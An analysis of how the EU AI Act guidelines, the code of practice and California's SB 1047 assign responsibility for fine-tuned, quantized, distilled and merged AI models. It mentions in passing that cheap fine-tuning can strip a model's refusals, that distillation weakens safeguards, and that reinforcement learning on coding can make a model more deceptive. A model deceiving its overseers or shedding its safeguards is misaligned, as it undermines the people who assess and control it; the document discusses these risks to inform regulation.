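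The Commission chose the one-third threshold because it expects that much extra training to change a model in ways that matter to regulators and to companies building on it. The training will probably also involve a lot of new data, which may raise copyright questions. For systemic-risk models, the Commission also says that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The original assessment therefore no longer covers the modified version.

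The threshold is a fraction because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed FLOP threshold could apply to people who modify large models but not to those who do the same thing to small ones.

The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect measure of capability and that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. It expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Some evidence supports this expectation. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* cites an estimate that post-training may have made up 40% of all the compute used for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. But OpenAI did that training itself, and few outsiders have a comparable budget.

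### Counting the compute

For many language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

C = 6PD

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute was 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is 1.2 × 10^25. Full fine-tuning takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) = 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token.

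| Tokens used in full fine-tuning | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million (5,000 letters of 1,000 tokens, used three times) | 3.6 × 10^19 | 0.0001% | Far below the threshold |
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.007% | Far below the threshold |
| 1.4 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9% | Reaches the fallback threshold |
| 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 33% | Reaches the normal threshold |

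Full fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so it exceeds the threshold only when it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training. If H100 chips run at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples, 10,000 of them would need about four weeks to process 5 trillion tokens and about eight minutes to process 1 billion. LoRA trains only small adapters, but the model still has to process every token and pass the errors back through its layers. LoRA therefore uses roughly two-thirds as much compute as full fine-tuning and would exceed the threshold at about 7.5 trillion tokens.

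The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. Many large open-weight models use only some of their weights for each token. For these, a modifier can count the operations the model actually performs, or multiply the number of chips by the running time, peak speed and average utilisation.

The rule is stricter when the original's compute is unknown. In the example, the true threshold is 3.6 times the fallback, and it is higher than the fallback for any original trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The difference can be much larger for ordinary models. If an original took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the true threshold would be 50 times the fallback. A developer that publishes its training compute therefore raises the threshold for anyone who modifies its model.

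For ordinary models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights as training compute. For systemic-risk models, and for deciding whether a model is one, it uses a cumulative figure that covers nearly all compute used to improve the model's capabilities.

| Computation | Included in the cumulative figure? |
|---|---|
| Training that updates the weights | Yes |
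| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Yes |
| Training the models whose weights go into a merge | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developers something | No |

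Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can greatly increase a modifier's total. Suppose a modifier has a model write 100 answers to each question and then trains the same model on the best ten. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the answers are equally long, generation adds 200 units of compute to the 60 units for training. The total is then more than four times the training compute alone, so the modifier would reach the threshold with less than a quarter as many training tokens.

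Compute estimates may be off by 30%. If the estimates for the original model and the modification were off by that much in opposite directions, a modification reported as using 18% of the original's compute could really have used more than a third, and one reported as using 61% could have used less than a third. This uncertainty matters little at present because few modifications come near that range.

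### What a new provider has to do

If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The Commission expects the modifier to document its changes, including new training data, for companies that build on the model and for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The modifier also needs a copyright policy and a public summary for the data it used. A modifier based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. Modifiers that release the weights under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from all these duties except the copyright policy and the data summary.

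None of these duties requires a new assessment of large-scale risks, so an ordinary model can legally count as a new model after modification without anyone having to test whether it now helps people make weapons.

The duties are much heavier if the original was a systemic-risk model. The Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and releasing it as open source does not exempt the modifier. The modifier has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It also has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The guidelines limit the documentation and copyright duties to the modification but do not repeat that limit for the risk assessment, so the modifier apparently has to assess the whole model. It may be able to reuse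 evidence that still applies.

A modifier can argue in its notification that its model is not among the most advanced and so does not belong in the category, for example because the extra training made it better at one narrow task and worse at everything else. The duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the category, because they are a way of managing the risk once the model is in it.

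Companies that modify a model purely for internal use can often avoid these duties. CERRE notes that this exemption does not apply if the internal process is essential to a service for others, if it affects people's rights, or if the model carries systemic risk. An internal model could therefore lose the exemption without any change to its weights, for example if a service for customers came to depend on it.

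### Modifications that the threshold misses

The guidelines do not explain how the general rules apply when a downstream modifier quantizes, distills or merges a model, or removes its safeguards. The results for these cases are therefore inferences from those rules.

Quantization involves little or no training, so it uses almost no compute compared with training the original. A compute threshold seems adequate for 8-bit copies, but some 4-bit copies refuse far less often than their originals. For a highly capable model, a large fall in refusals might well be a significant change in systemic risk, but the person who made the copy couldn't tell that from the compute records.

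How the rule applies to distillation depends on which model counts as the original. If it is the model that the student started from, the threshold is a third of that model's training compute. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train its R1 students. Even at 10,000 tokens each, those samples would total 8 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the data for a starting model trained on 15 trillion. Distillation can therefore make a model much more capable while using far less compute than the threshold. A company that trains a student from scratch is the provider of its own model. In both cases the teacher's training compute does not count, so the student of a systemic-risk model can stay far below 10^25 FLOP.

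The Commission can still designate such a student as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities. Hacker and Holweg would go further and generally treat a distilled model as new. They would also presume it has the teacher's capabilities unless there is evidence that it doesn't. This presumption fits the evidence on capability reasonably well for large students but less well for very small ones.

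Merging can produce the opposite problem. Averaging two models takes almost no compute, but the cumulative figure includes the training of both. If each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model would total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and fall into the systemic-risk category, even if it were no more capable than either parent. It is also unclear how to apply the one-third rule. If one parent is treated as the original, the modification in this example takes 100% of the original's training compute when the other parent's training is counted, but almost none when only the averaging is. Most merges combine two versions of the same base model, and the guidelines do not specify whether to count the shared training twice.

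The threshold works worst when someone removes a model's safeguards. Training the 400-billion-parameter model five times on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens would take about one thirty-millionth of its original compute. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still find that this training had significantly changed the systemic risk and treat the modifier as a provider. That seems the better reading of the guidelines. But people who deliberately remove refusals often do so anonymously and are unlikely to notify anyone.

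The rule also becomes more lenient as the original model's training compute increases. In the example, a modifier could use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below one third, even though a model trained from scratch with that much compute would be presumed under the Act to carry systemic risk.

The Commission's April 2025 draft had an additional rule for original models just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. As Hacker and Holweg describe it, a modifier would also have become a provider if its training pushed the combined compute past that threshold. They approved of the rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the duties by dividing a model's development among several firms. The final guidelines have no such separate rule for modifiers. Someone who adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 brings the total above 10^25 but uses only 31% of the original's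 compute, which is below the one-third threshold.

A modifier could also cross the threshold in small steps. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines do not settle whether successive modifications by the same company add up. If they do, twelve monthly updates of 3% each would total 36%, which is over the one-third threshold. Orrick advises modifiers to track their changes, which is sensible and takes little effort.

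### Who is responsible below the threshold

Almost all modifiers stay below the one-third threshold, so their modified models are not legally new. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for these models. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the provider what they changed, so the provider may be unable to keep its documentation up to date.

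Hacker and Holweg think it makes no sense to give the original provider duties for fine-tuning it often won't know about. The guidelines fit their view better, because they treat further development as part of the same model's life if the provider does it or has it done, but "different considerations apply" if another actor modifies the model. If that is right, nobody has a duty under the rules for general-purpose models to reassess an ordinary fine-tuned version.

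The original provider still has some responsibility, at least for a systemic-risk model. The Commission makes modifiers responsible for large modifications because the provider cannot foresee their effects. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should consider them in its own assessment, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It is reasonable to expect this for the loss of refusals, a predictable result of publishing weights, but less so for emergent misalignment, which is much harder to predict.

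It is sometimes unclear who modified a model. When a customer uploads data to an online fine-tuning service, the original provider usually runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor. The original provider may therefore be responsible for the fine-tuned model as a version of its own.

Orrick suggests that a licensee also becomes the provider if it markets a modified model under its own name, however little compute it used. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar conclusion by analogy with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, though they think a company could avoid this by using an invented name that doesn't suggest it helped to develop the model. The guidelines' section on modifiers does not address branding. The hospital supplier from the earlier example could lower the risk of being treated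 as the provider by presenting its product as an application built on the original model and naming that model clearly.

Companies that license their models can close part of the gap by contract. Orrick recommends terms that require customers to report modifications, supply documentation and allow audits, and that limit what customers may change. This is harder for developers of free open-weight models, because they are exempt from the documentation duties only if they let anyone modify the model freely. The Commission still accepts some proportionate, safety-related restrictions on dangerous uses.

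A modifier below the threshold can still be liable for harm, because the guidelines apply only to the AI Act. Under the revised EU Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as a manufacturer. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 2026. According to Hacker and Holweg, it covers death, injury and damage to consumers' property or data. Other harms, such as defamation, fall under national law.

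Hacker and Holweg would assign liability by testing both versions of the model. If only the modified version produces the harmful output, the modifier is liable. If the original also produces it, the original's provider is liable. Both may be liable if each contributed to the harm. The hospital supplier therefore has both a legal and a technical reason to keep a copy of the original and the results of its comparison.

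### A test that combines compute and consequences

Hacker and Holweg want the law to catch modifications that are small but dangerous. They propose that a modifier become a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute, or if a structured review finds that the modification creates a major risk. They call this "compute and consequence scanning". The review draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. Hacker and Holweg rejected a test based on compute alone. They also considered treating every fine-tune as significant until tests showed otherwise, but thought this would overburden companies that lack the skills to run the tests.

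Fine-tuning on carefully selected industrial data would usually pass the review, but fine-tuning on hate speech or changing the weights to remove refusals would not. The review would also cover changes that leave the weights alone. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally be acceptable, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files could make the company a provider. The modifier would need a full risk assessment if the systemic risk had changed, but would have only the documentation and copyright duties if the added risk was not systemic.

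This proposal fits the evidence on safeguards better than a compute threshold does, but it relies on modifiers to assess their own changes. A company takes on new duties only if it finds a major risk, so it can avoid them by looking less carefully. A review on paper would also miss some problems, since training on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals and two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. Hacker and Holweg ask for testing in some cases, such as reinforcement learning. For most other modifications, running a few hundred refusal prompts on the original and modified models would probably reveal more than discussing what might go wrong.

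Hacker and Holweg were responding to the April 2025 draft, but the one-third threshold remained in the final text. The European Commission defends it as letting the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. Compute is also easier to verify than whether a risk is "major", because a company can calculate its share in minutes and a regulator can check the records, while two careful reviewers might disagree about the risk.

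These are good arguments for using compute to decide who should file documentation, but less convincing ones for exempting everyone below the one-third threshold from safety tests. The law could require a short comparison of the modified model's refusals with the original's, without imposing all the duties of a provider. This would address much of the problem with little extra work.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

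Elsewhere, the AI Act does ask whether a change affects risk. "High-risk systems" are AI products for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and some medical devices. Before such a product goes on the market, it needs a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. CERRE explains how the Act treats later changes:

- Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.
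- Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment.
- Under Article 25, a third party that makes such a change becomes the provider. So does one that turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use.

This test doesn't depend on compute. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer has a system that ranks job applicants. The retailer starts using it to evaluate employees for promotion as well, feeds in their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos. CERRE thinks this would probably be a substantial modification, even though it might involve very little training. Retraining the system each year on recent applications might not be, especially if this was planned for in the original assessment.

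The provider can therefore cover some future changes by assessing a wider range of versions at the start. When a new assessment is needed, the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on EU product rules, does not require companies to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. The company keeps the evidence that still holds and replaces the rest, which is more precise than treating the whole model as either old or new.

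CERRE warns that this framework does not transfer directly to general-purpose systems, because those systems have no initial conformity assessment for a defined purpose. The objection is weaker for systemic-risk models, because their providers have to assess them and could record which modifications they considered.

Judging each change by its effects can still miss problems. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. A planned update to the first system would probably not be substantial, but it could make the alarms less reliable even though the second system had not been changed. A series of minor updates can also amount to a substantial change. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check for this, and weigh it against the extra work for companies. The paper raises this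 idea even though it would add to the duties of companies that supported or contributed to the series in which it was published, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The high-risk rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

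The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is unclear whether any recipient had become a provider by modifying someone else's model.

Modifiers should keep their compute records for a long time. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. A company that wrongly concluded in 2026 that it was below the threshold could therefore still be fined in the 2030s.

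The threshold may change before then. In May 2026 the European Commission's download page still listed only the July 2025 text of the guidelines, but the Commission has committed to reviewing them in light of experience, new technology and court rulings. A modifier relying on the one-third figure should therefore check that it is still current before each large training run.

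## How EU rules treat a developer's own later versions

The one-third rule applies only when someone else modifies a model. If the original provider trains it further, it legally remains the same model, however much compute the extra training uses. EU rules instead require the provider to keep its documentation up to date and, for systemic-risk models, its risk assessment as well. Most of the detail is in the voluntary code of practice.

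### One model from one pre-training run

In the 2025 guidelines, a model's "lifecycle" begins at the start of its large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities. The European Commission treats everything developed from that run by the provider, or by another company on its behalf, as the same model, before and after release. Developers distil, quantize and merge models repeatedly and in combination, so the Commission thought it too hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

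Suppose a company pre-trains a large model in January and releases a chat version in June, a 4-bit copy in July and a version with much more reinforcement learning in December. Under EU rules, these are all one model, even if the December version can do things the June version couldn't.

The rule is less clear for a version that draws on two pre-training runs. A student model made by pruning and retraining its teacher comes from the teacher's run. A student with its own pre-training run looks more like a separate model, though the guidelines mention distillation as one way of developing a single model. The provider's duties for a systemic-risk model also cover a student that is part of it, but a separate student trained with less than 10^25 FLOP normally wouldn't be a systemic-risk model, because the teacher's compute doesn't count toward that threshold.

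Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, even when a new version counts as the same model. The guidelines suggest combining ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Providers of other models must keep the documentation up to date but have no duty to assess systemic risk.

A model can move into the systemic-risk category during its lifecycle. The provider has to estimate the total training compute before pre-training starts and monitor it afterwards. If later training raises the total above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for that category.

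### The draft's "distinct models" and "model versions"

The Commission first planned to apply compute thresholds to providers' own changes too. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* separated "distinct models" from "model versions". Another large pre-training run always produced a distinct model. A modification by the same provider could also produce one, depending on the compute it used:

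- Above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the result was a distinct model for the duties that apply to all providers, such as documentation.
- Above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the draft presumed a significant change in systemic risk, which made the result a distinct model for risk assessment too.

Under the draft, anything else was a version of the same model. Each distinct model needed its own documentation, training-data summary and, if it carried systemic risk, its own risk assessment. A new version could also need a new assessment, but the draft left it to the code of practice to specify when.

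These were fixed amounts of compute, a third of the thresholds for the two legal categories at the time. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, full fine-tuning would have reached the lower amount after about 1.4 billion tokens and the higher one after about 1.4 trillion. A model fine-tuned with compute between those amounts would have counted as a distinct model for documentation but only as a version for risk assessment. A company with many products built on one large model could have needed a separate set of documents for each.

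The final guidelines dropped both thresholds for the provider's own changes, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* (2025) notes. This simplified the rules and avoided giving the same weights two legal statuses. It also fits the technical evidence better in one respect, since a provider can no longer cite low compute use as a sign that a change is safe.

The final guidelines no longer set a fixed point at which the provider must assess a heavily retrained model separately. Much now depends on whether the provider thinks the risk has changed. The guidelines also leave unclear whether resuming pre-training on a very large new dataset counts as a second large pre-training run or as further development of the same model. The draft's thresholds would at least have given a provisional answer.

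Lawyers have also criticised the reliance on compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that fine-tuning open-weight models has in some cases quickly and materially changed their capabilities, with modest data and far less than a third of the original compute. The draft's thresholds for providers would have had the same weakness. The objection applies less to the lifecycle rule, under which even a small change by the provider can require a new assessment.

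### The same change by a different company

The lifecycle rule and the one-third rule can give opposite results for identical weights.

| Change | Made by the original provider | Made by another company |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a systemic-risk model with 0.01% of its original compute | Same model, and the provider must keep its assessment up to date | The company normally does not become a provider |
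| Training a systemic-risk model further with half its original compute | Same model, with the same continuing duty | The company becomes the provider of the modified model and has to assess it |
| Adding 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to an ordinary model trained with 8 × 10^24 | The model passes 10^25 and becomes a systemic-risk model | The company used only 31% of the original compute, so it normally does not become a provider |
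| Significantly changing, in 2026, a model released before August 2025 | The provider has until August 2027 to comply | The company probably has to comply at once |

The last row follows from a transitional rule. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole lifecycle. A version released in 2026 can therefore use the later deadline if it comes from the same pre-training run as a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) infers that another company that significantly changes such a model after August 2025 does not get the later deadline, but it expects questions about how to apply this in practice.

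There is a reasonable case for treating the original provider differently from another company that modifies the model. The original provider already has duties for the model and usually has the tests, training records and earlier versions. Another company starts with no duties, so the law must set a point at which they begin. But the transitional rule is harder to defend on grounds of risk. A provider that keeps building on an old training run can delay its duties, while one that starts a new run cannot, even though much of a new version's ability can come from recent training in either case.

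### Light checks between full assessments

The guidelines don't specify which changes require a new assessment. The code of practice's Safety and Security chapter covers this for companies that sign it. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way, and can expect more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

According to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A risk assessment generally has to cover the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

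Between full assessments, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated and needn't meet the chapter's full standards for testing. They choose the trigger points for these evaluations in advance and justify them. The triggers can depend on factors such as time, training compute, stage of development or who has access. If the results look worrying, signatories have to test more broadly or deeply, or start a full assessment.

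METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In it, an imaginary developer runs light evaluations each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools or letting more teams use it. The developer also runs them before using the model for major internal operations and when benchmarks reveal new abilities. METR doesn't claim the template is enough to make the risks acceptable.

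A provider that runs light checks on a new version of its model, such as a quantized one, should test refusals as well as answer quality.

### When a Model Report needs an update

Before release, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report also has to list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions are reassessment triggers, because the signatory has to update the report if one occurs.

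More generally, the provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe something has "materially undermined" its explanation. Samwald and colleagues' examples include changes to the model's abilities, tendencies, tools or uses, and serious incidents involving the model or a similar one. The provider may also have to update the report if better evaluation methods suggest the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

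| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The provider deliberately makes a change that undermines the explanation, and releases it | It must finish the full assessment and the updated report before the release |
| An incident, a new test or another development undermines the explanation | It must update the report within a reasonable time after learning of the problem |
| The model is among the provider's most capable on the market | It must send an updated report at least every six months, with three exceptions |
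| The provider has approved an updated report internally | It must give the AI Office access within five business days |

The provider can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources haven't changed since the last report. It can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the provider identified.

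Each update includes a log of changes and is based on a full assessment, but the provider can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. For example, if a new version has more training in cybersecurity, the provider might repeat the hacking and refusal tests but keep the analysis of who would want to attack a power grid.

The deadlines leave a gap in outside oversight. The provider must finish its own work before releasing a material change, but the AI Office may receive the report afterwards. A provider acting in good faith can submit an interim report and delay the full one by up to another 15 business days. The provider is also the first to judge whether a change is material, so an overconfident provider could release an update without a full assessment.

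Under the six-month rule, a provider that releases an update every month and considers each one too small to need a new report must still assess their combined effect twice a year. The rule applies only to the provider's most capable models. A cheaper model with many more users could go much longer without a full assessment if no single change seemed material.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

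A signatory can apply lighter rules to a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. The comparison is between individual versions, so a signatory can apparently compare a new version with an older version of the same model. It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The older version must first qualify as a "safe reference model". This normally means the provider has fully assessed it, found the risk acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no good reason to think the risk is unacceptable.

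The new version then has to meet three conditions:

1. The provider does not foresee a materially different way in which the harm could happen.
2. The new version scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider can ignore small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other grounds to expect one.

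The margin of error matters because benchmark scores are noisy. Suppose a provider runs ten independent benchmarks on two equally capable versions, and each version has an even chance of scoring higher on each benchmark. The new version would score higher on at least one of them about 999 times in 1,000. Samwald and colleagues don't define "negligible", but they require a wider safety margin when measurements are uncertain.

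Because only increases count against the new version, the provider can use a one-sided test. In the earlier example, that would lower the number of questions needed per benchmark from about 2,600 to about 1,855. A pass would cover only capability, so the provider would still have to compare the safeguards and tendencies.

| Duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have independent experts evaluate the model | Relaxed for the risk in question |
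| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Relaxed for the risk in question |
| Update the Model Report every six months | Relaxed if the status covers every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the Model Report, where otherwise necessary | Relaxed |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where otherwise necessary | Relaxed if all the company's models have the status |
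| Identify risks, run internal evaluations and decide whether the risks are acceptable | Remains, with reuse of evidence that still applies |
| Send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the status | Remains |
| Update the report if something materially undermines its conclusions | Remains |
| Maintain safeguards, monitor the model and report serious incidents | Remains |

The status therefore saves the provider little internal work. It mainly removes outside checks, and outsiders would be best placed to notice a mistake in the comparison. Skipping them is reasonable for an older or clearly weaker model, because qualified evaluators are scarce. It is riskier for a version that only just meets the conditions, because the provider makes that judgement and benefits from it.

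The conditions for a reference model also have a weakness, because a model that reached the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the full assessment. It must still meet the other conditions, but a provider could end up comparing a new version with one that nobody had tested to the current standard.

A reference can later lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risk is unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another reference or complete the duties it had skipped. But the reference could keep its status if the provider raised its risk rating slightly, for example from "very low" to "low", and still considered the risk acceptable.

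### A smaller distilled version

A provider might distil an assessed systemic-risk model into a smaller, cheaper one. If the smaller model is much weaker than the original, it will probably meet the benchmark condition, but the provider would need benchmarks for the specific dangers.

The student could still fail the other two conditions. Kini and colleagues found that distillation can greatly weaken safeguards. A smaller model is also cheaper to run in large numbers. If the provider offered the teacher only online but published the student's weights, attackers could permanently remove the student's safeguards, which would be a materially different way for harm to happen.

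How the student compares with the teacher depends on why the provider accepted the teacher's risk. If the teacher failed at bioweapons tasks even without its refusals, a clearly weaker student should qualify for the status on that risk. If the teacher could do the tasks but refusals and filters kept the risk acceptable, the student's lower scores are much less reassuring. A student with 90% of the teacher's ability and half its resistance to jailbreaks could be more dangerous than the teacher. Before claiming the status, the provider should test the student's safeguards and check whether it picked up any worrying tendencies from the teacher.

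### An update with more reinforcement learning

Suppose the provider gives the original model more reinforcement learning to make it better at long programming tasks. The update is part of the same model, but it will probably fail the benchmark condition for cyberattacks, because programming and hacking skills overlap. If the improvement undermines the old explanation of why the risk was acceptable, the provider must finish a full assessment before releasing the update.

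The update might still qualify as "similarly safe or safer" for biological risk if the biology scores and safeguards haven't changed. The provider could then skip the independent evaluation for biology, but not for cyberattacks. If the model was among its most capable, the provider would also have to keep sending reports every six months, because the exception to that requirement applies only if the update qualifies for every identified risk.

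Unchanged capability scores would not be enough to show that the risk of losing control of the model had stayed the same. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks can make a model more deceptive, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, so the provider should test for deceptive tendencies even if the update barely improves the model's skills.

Each small update can also become the reference for the next, so gains that the provider considers too small to matter can add up. The provider must still decide each time whether the total risk is acceptable, but no outsider has to check that decision. Comparing every update with the last independently tested version would show the total gain since that version, but the chapter doesn't require this.

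## California's SB 1047 and later US rules on modified models

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have kept the original developer responsible for most modified versions of its largest models, including versions made by people unknown to it. Responsibility would have passed to someone else only after a very large and expensive fine-tuning run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so it never took effect, but it specified an original developer's responsibility for other people's changes in much more detail than the EU rules do. Lawmakers rewrote the line between the original developer's responsibility and the modifier's three times in about three months.

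### Covered models and their derivatives

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model trained from scratch was covered if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The compute threshold was ten times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. As of June 2024, the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

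Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Under the same assumptions as the earlier EU example, a run of that size would take about ten weeks on 10,000 H100 chips.

Below that line, the bill used the term "covered model derivative". It listed four kinds:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had changed after training in a way unrelated to fine-tuning
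- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data. That would include continued pre-training and probably reinforcement learning. Derivatives also included copies changed in ways unrelated to fine-tuning, such as being given new tools, so a derivative could have exactly the same weights as the original. A quantized copy was probably a derivative too. A merge of two models might have counted as a copy combined with other software, since another part of the bill treated other models as software.

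Distillation does not fit the list well. A student model trained from scratch on a covered model's answers is not a copy of that model, however much it learned from them, so the bill would not have covered it unless its own training was large enough to make it a covered model.

### A gap in the wording

The $10 million condition on fine-tuned derivatives looks like a drafting mistake. If someone spends $200 fine-tuning a covered model to remove its refusals, the run is far too small to create a new covered model. Under a literal reading, the result isn't a fine-tuned derivative either, because the run cost less than $10 million. The same problem arises if compute becomes so cheap that a run exceeding 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs less than $10 million.

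| Fine-tuning compute | Cost | Status under the literal text |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $10 million or less | Not on the list of derivatives, unless combined with other software |
| Below 3 × 10^25 FLOP | More than $10 million | Derivative |
| Above 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $10 million or less | Not on the list of derivatives, unless combined with other software |
| Above 3 × 10^25 FLOP | More than $10 million | New covered model |

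The legislature probably meant a fine-tuned model to remain a derivative if it missed either limit. The June version defined a fine-tuned derivative without a cost condition. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains the August text, also describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. A court might have followed that reading, since the bill's terms were to be interpreted liberally.

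The mistake might have mattered less than it seems, because the bill also dealt with harm that a covered model had "materially enabled". If a developer published a model and someone cheaply turned it into a weapon-making assistant, the state could have argued that the original model enabled the harm, whatever the legal status of the modified copy.

### What the original developer owed

SB 1047 required the developer of a covered model to write a safety and security protocol before training it. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, including the possibility that someone would use the model to create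 another covered model.

Some duties covered all derivatives, while others covered only those that the developer controlled.

| Duty | Derivatives it covered |
|---|---|
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Those the developer controlled |
| Be able to shut the model down | Those the developer controlled |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Those the developer controlled |
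| Have a procedure for testing whether derivatives pose an unreasonable risk | All |
| Take reasonable care to build in safeguards against critical harm | All |
| Take reasonable care to make harmful actions traceable to the model | All |
| Refrain from release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | All |

A developer that published its weights therefore did not have to shut down or monitor copies on other people's computers, but before release it had to consider what others might do with the weights. It is sensible to impose the duty then, because after release the developer can no longer keep the weights private.

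The bill let derivatives rely on much of the original model's assessment. Before releasing a covered model or a derivative of it, the developer had to assess whether the *covered model* could cause critical harm, but the bill did not clearly require a new assessment of each derivative. The developer had to keep detailed enough records of its tests for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first release, though a derivative needed no separate statement if the original had one.

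The same seems to have applied to the developer's own updates. A new version made with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP of extra training was at most a derivative, so no rule clearly required a full assessment before its release. The developer still had to take reasonable care and re-evaluate its model's capabilities and safeguards every year, and from 2026 it would also have needed an annual independent audit. But if the developer released several versions a year, a substantially better one could have reached users months before the next annual check. The EU code is stricter because signatories must finish a full assessment before releasing a change that undermines the previous assessment.

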